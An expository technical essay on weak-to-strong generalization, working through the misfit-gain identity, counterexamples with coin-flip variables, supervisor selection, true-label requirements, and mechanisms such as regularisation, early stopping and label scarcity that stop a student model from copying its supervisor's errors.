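*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The student is a pretrained model, and only its last layer is trained, which limits the functions it can learn. It predicts a number, and training picks the function that comes closest to the supervisor's labels.

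For each question, let f be the right answer, g the supervisor's label and s the trained student's answer. Three averages over all questions matter:

- supervisor's error = average of (g − f)²
- student's error = average of (s − f)²
- misfit = average of (g − s)², which is how much the student still disagrees with its supervisor after training

Since g − f = (g − s) + (s − f), squaring and averaging gives

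supervisor's error = misfit + student's error + 2 × average of (g − s)(s − f)

If the student can represent the truth, the last term is zero. The student can then represent both s and f, and therefore also their difference. If g − s had any overlap with that difference, the student could have moved closer to the supervisor's labels by adding or subtracting a little of it. But s is already as close as the student can get, so there is no overlap, and

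student's error = supervisor's error − misfit

This is Pythagoras' theorem, with functions in place of points. The student's gain equals its disagreement with the supervisor because the student disagrees only where it can't represent the supervisor's label, and it can represent the truth completely.

The equality holds when the student's functions form a flat space, as they do for a linear layer with no limit on its weights. Charikar and colleagues' theorem covers any convex set of functions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of any two of its members. The last term can then be positive, so the gain is at least the misfit.

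If the student can't represent the whole truth, it has some error even after training on true labels, which we call its floor. The supervisor's error then consists of an inherited part, which the student can represent, and a filtered part, which it can't.

- supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part
- student's error = inherited part + floor

Training on the weak labels therefore helps only if the filtered part is larger than the floor.

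#### What fails for language models

| Assumption | Whether it holds for a fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|
| Training minimises squared error | Usually not, because most training uses cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the labels |
| The student chooses from a fixed convex set | Not if fine-tuning changes the inner layers; with cross-entropy, not even if it changes only the last layer |
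| The student can represent the truth | No, since strong models still make errors after training on true labels |
| The student finds the best fit to unlimited weak labels | Only approximately |

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy. This version requires swapping the student's and supervisor's predictions in the standard training objective. It also replaces the student's last layer with a mixture of many such layers, to make the set of functions nearly convex.

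They tested it with GPT-2 supervising larger models of the same family, and with AlexNet supervising better image models. As expected, students that disagreed more with their supervisor had lower error, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Misfit and gain matched more closely when they measured error against the best strong model's predictions instead of the truth, so much of the discrepancy came from the student's inability to represent the truth.

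*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the assumptions that the set is convex and contains the truth but adds an error term, so the guarantee is useful only when that term is smaller than the misfit. For an ordinary fine-tuned language model, the identity explains how a gain is possible but can't be used to reliably predict its size.

A student that disagrees with its supervisor can also be the worse of the two. When Charikar and colleagues gave two networks very little pretraining data, the smaller one learned the better representation. The larger one, acting as the student, then did worse than its supervisor by about as much as the two disagreed.

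### The same labels, with opposite results

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs an example in which nobody can tell from the weak labels whether training on them will help. The input is three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The average square of a sum such as 2u + z + v is the sum of its squared coefficients, here 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The true label is either u/2 + v or its negative.

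| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor minus truth | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's squared error | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's squared error | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | +3 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Student's error after training on true labels | 1 | 1 |

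In both cases the student drops v. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor was right about v, so the student loses something correct. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the supervisor had the wrong sign on v, so dropping it removes an error of 4 and leaves the student with only its floor of 1.

The supervisor's labels, the student's answers and the misfit are the same in both cases, so collecting more unlabelled questions or training more students can't tell the cases apart. Any method of guessing whether the student will beat its supervisor must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Telling them apart requires ground-truth labels or some other information about the truth.

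### The most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher

A student inherits only part of a supervisor's error, so the supervisor's overall accuracy can be misleading. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the student can represent u but not v, and we assume the truth lies within what the student can represent.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Label minus truth | u + v | 2v |
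| Supervisor's squared error | 2 | 4 |
| Student's squared error | 1 | 0 |

Supervisor B has twice the error of supervisor A, but its student is perfect because it can't learn any of B's mistakes.

Combining supervisors can also make the labels more accurate without improving the student. If one supervisor's error is u + v and another's is u − v, averaging their labels halves the error from 2 to 1, but the student inherits the same error, u, whether it learns from either supervisor or from the average. The correlation between judges' errors determines how much a panel's verdicts improve, but a student benefits only if the errors it inherits cancel.

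It's also a mistake to choose the supervisor whose student improves on it the most, because that student can still be worse than another supervisor's. Li and Cai's coin-flip example has a second supervisor, which gives the label −2u + z − v. If the truth is u/2 + v, this supervisor has an error of 11.25 and its student has an error of 8.25, an improvement of 3. The original supervisor's student does worse than its supervisor, but its error is 4.25, about half that of the second supervisor's student.

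Knowing that the student can represent the truth isn't enough to choose the better supervisor. Suppose the truth is either u/2 or −u/2. The misfit identity then holds, and each supervisor's student gains exactly 1 in both cases. But the original supervisor is the better teacher if the truth is u/2, and the second is better if it is −u/2.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, but 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai did not test real models. They cite a study by Goel and colleagues, which paired four weak language models with three stronger ones on 15 tasks, as evidence that the student's gain depends on how the two models' knowledge complements each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

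Charikar and colleagues propose choosing the supervisor with the lowest error minus misfit. They tested this rule on eight supervisors that predicted a chemical property of molecules. The rule picked the supervisor with the best student, whose error was 1.07, compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the other students. But that supervisor was also the largest, so choosing by size would have worked just as well. The rule also requires ground-truth labels to measure each supervisor's error.

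Li and Cai prove that the student's error can remain undetermined even with complete information about the size of several supervisors' errors and how they overlap. In experiments that use small models in place of people, a model could therefore be as accurate as people and share some of their mistakes, but still teach a student quite different things than people would.

### How many true labels settle the choice

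The number of true labels needed depends on the decision they inform, such as whether to train a student on a supervisor's labels or use those labels directly. It rises with the noise in the true labels and with the inverse square of the gain or loss to detect, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels.

Li and Cai simulated how many true labels were needed to keep the chance of any wrong verdict at 10%. When the same unknown fact about the truth decided the verdict for every supervisor, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the verdict for each supervisor depended on a different unknown fact, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

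The other decision is how much weight to give each supervisor. If the student can train on unlimited unlabelled questions, then

expected extra error ≤ V × (number of supervisors − 1) / number of true labels

The extra error is how much the student's error exceeds that of a student trained with the best possible weights, and V is an upper limit on the average square of a true label. If the labels are +1 and −1, V is 1, so with five supervisors and 100 true labels the extra error is at most 0.04 on average. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. The size of the student doesn't appear in the formula because the true labels are used only to choose between a few supervisors, not to teach the student the task.

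Without true labels, equal weights are the safest choice in the coin-flip example. A student trained on the average of the two supervisors' labels has an error of 2.25 whichever truth holds. The better supervisor has an error of 3.25, and the best possible weights would give the student an error of 2.

These results assume squared error, a student whose answers depend linearly on its labels, and the same training settings for every supervisor. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model doesn't meet the linearity condition. The labelled questions must also be a random sample that includes the cases that matter. If 1% of questions are of a type on which the supervisors differ, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

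Training the student directly on true labels may be better if there are enough of them. Weak supervisors are worth using when true labels are few compared with the complexity of the task and some mixture of the supervisors comes close to the truth.

### Other reasons a student might not copy

Charikar and colleagues' explanation depends on the student having a richer representation than the supervisor. They compare the student to a multilingual person learning Italian, who can draw on Spanish and French. But a richer student can also represent more of the supervisor's mistakes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that if the student can represent the supervisor's labels exactly, it will copy them exactly and gain nothing. To improve on the supervisor, the student needs a representation that fits the truth better than it fits the supervisor's errors.

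A better representation also can't supply everything the labels lack. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses students in linear regression. The student copies the teacher's error in the directions it learns well and suppresses much of the teacher's noise in the others. But if the teacher can't express part of the truth, its labels lead the student to discard that part even when the student could have learned it.

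#### Regularisation

Regularisation usually means a penalty on large weights, which makes a model respond less strongly to its training labels. A student with a heavier penalty than its supervisor can remove some of the noise that the supervisor fitted.

The penalty can also do harm. Li and Cai give the example of a student that learns to output half of whatever label it receives. If the truth is 1, a wrong label of 2 leads the student to the right answer, while a correct label of 1 leads it to answer 0.5. The penalty therefore helps when it happens to offset the supervisor's errors. Without it, a student given enough labels will generally copy any error it can represent.

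#### Early stopping

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied a student that could eventually copy its supervisor completely. Both models are simple networks in which only the last layer is trained. The supervisor has a finite number of neurons, and the student has infinitely many.

The student learns broad patterns quickly and fine detail slowly. Early in training, its error falls as it learns what the supervisor's labels get right. Later, it also learns the errors caused by the supervisor's limited size. Stopping in between can give the student a much lower error than the supervisor's, but with unlimited training it ends up with the same error.

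Their analysis also limits how much the student can improve on the supervisor. If always answering 0 would give an error of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01. The student gets within a constant factor of this limit for some simple targets, but may not for targets that combine simple and complex patterns, because each pattern can require a different stopping time. These results rest on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette checked in simulations but did not fully prove.

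Someone also has to know when to stop, which took true labels in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

#### Too few labels to copy from

A student can surpass its supervisor without any of these advantages. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for a supervisor and student that are the same kind of linear model. Both models use the same training rule, with no penalty or early stopping, and each learns the smallest weights that fit its labels exactly.

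Suppose an object's correct label is 3 × length, but the supervisor has learned 3 × length + 1 × width. The student sees one object, with length 1 and width 0, which the supervisor labels 3. The student learns the smallest weights that fit this label, 3 for length and 0 for width, which are correct. If the object had length 0 and width 1 instead, the student would learn only the supervisor's mistake, the weight of 1 on width. If the student saw both objects, it would copy the supervisor exactly.

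In general, the student copies the supervisor exactly if it has at least as many weak labels as the model has weights. With fewer labels, it loses part of what the supervisor learned, and it does better than the supervisor if that part contains more error than truth. The student tends to keep what the supervisor learned along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, it loses truth and error in the same proportion and cannot do better than the supervisor. In some of the cases that Zeinalpour and Najafi solved, the student does better whenever the number of labels is a fixed fraction, below one, of the number of weights. In others, that fraction must also be above a certain threshold.

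Something similar appears to happen in real language models. Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its teacher, even when the gap between the two was large. But the exact thresholds come from linear models, so they don't give a safe number of labels for a language model.

| What limits copying | When the student copies the errors after all |
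|---|---|
| The student's representation | When it can represent the errors |
| A penalty on large weights | When the penalty is too light and there are enough labels |
| Training time | When training continues for too long |
| The number of weak labels | When there are too many labels |

These explanations can lead to opposite advice about collecting more weak labels. If the student's representation already keeps the errors out, more labels help because they only reduce random variation. But if the errors are kept out by a shortage of labels, more labels will bring them back. Zeinalpour and Najafi found both patterns in a second model, in which the student has more features than the supervisor. Adding labels did harm when there were fewer labels than features, and helped when there were more labels than features.

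### Consistent mistakes

Random mistakes are the easiest for a student to avoid because they follow no pattern. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested this on problems involving long strings of digits. The models remained accurate even when up to 80% of the training data had random answers. Labels written by an earlier version of the model did more damage than randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy.

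*SIMIT* (2026) proposes that two sets of labels with the same error rate can have different effects because errors on questions the student already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes. A supervisor that resembles the student would therefore be a poor teacher even if it were fairly accurate.

If people's mistakes are as easy to imitate as Burns and colleagues fear, the student's representation will filter out few of them. Developers would have to rely on a penalty, short training or a small number of labels instead, and each also limits how much the student learns from what people get right.
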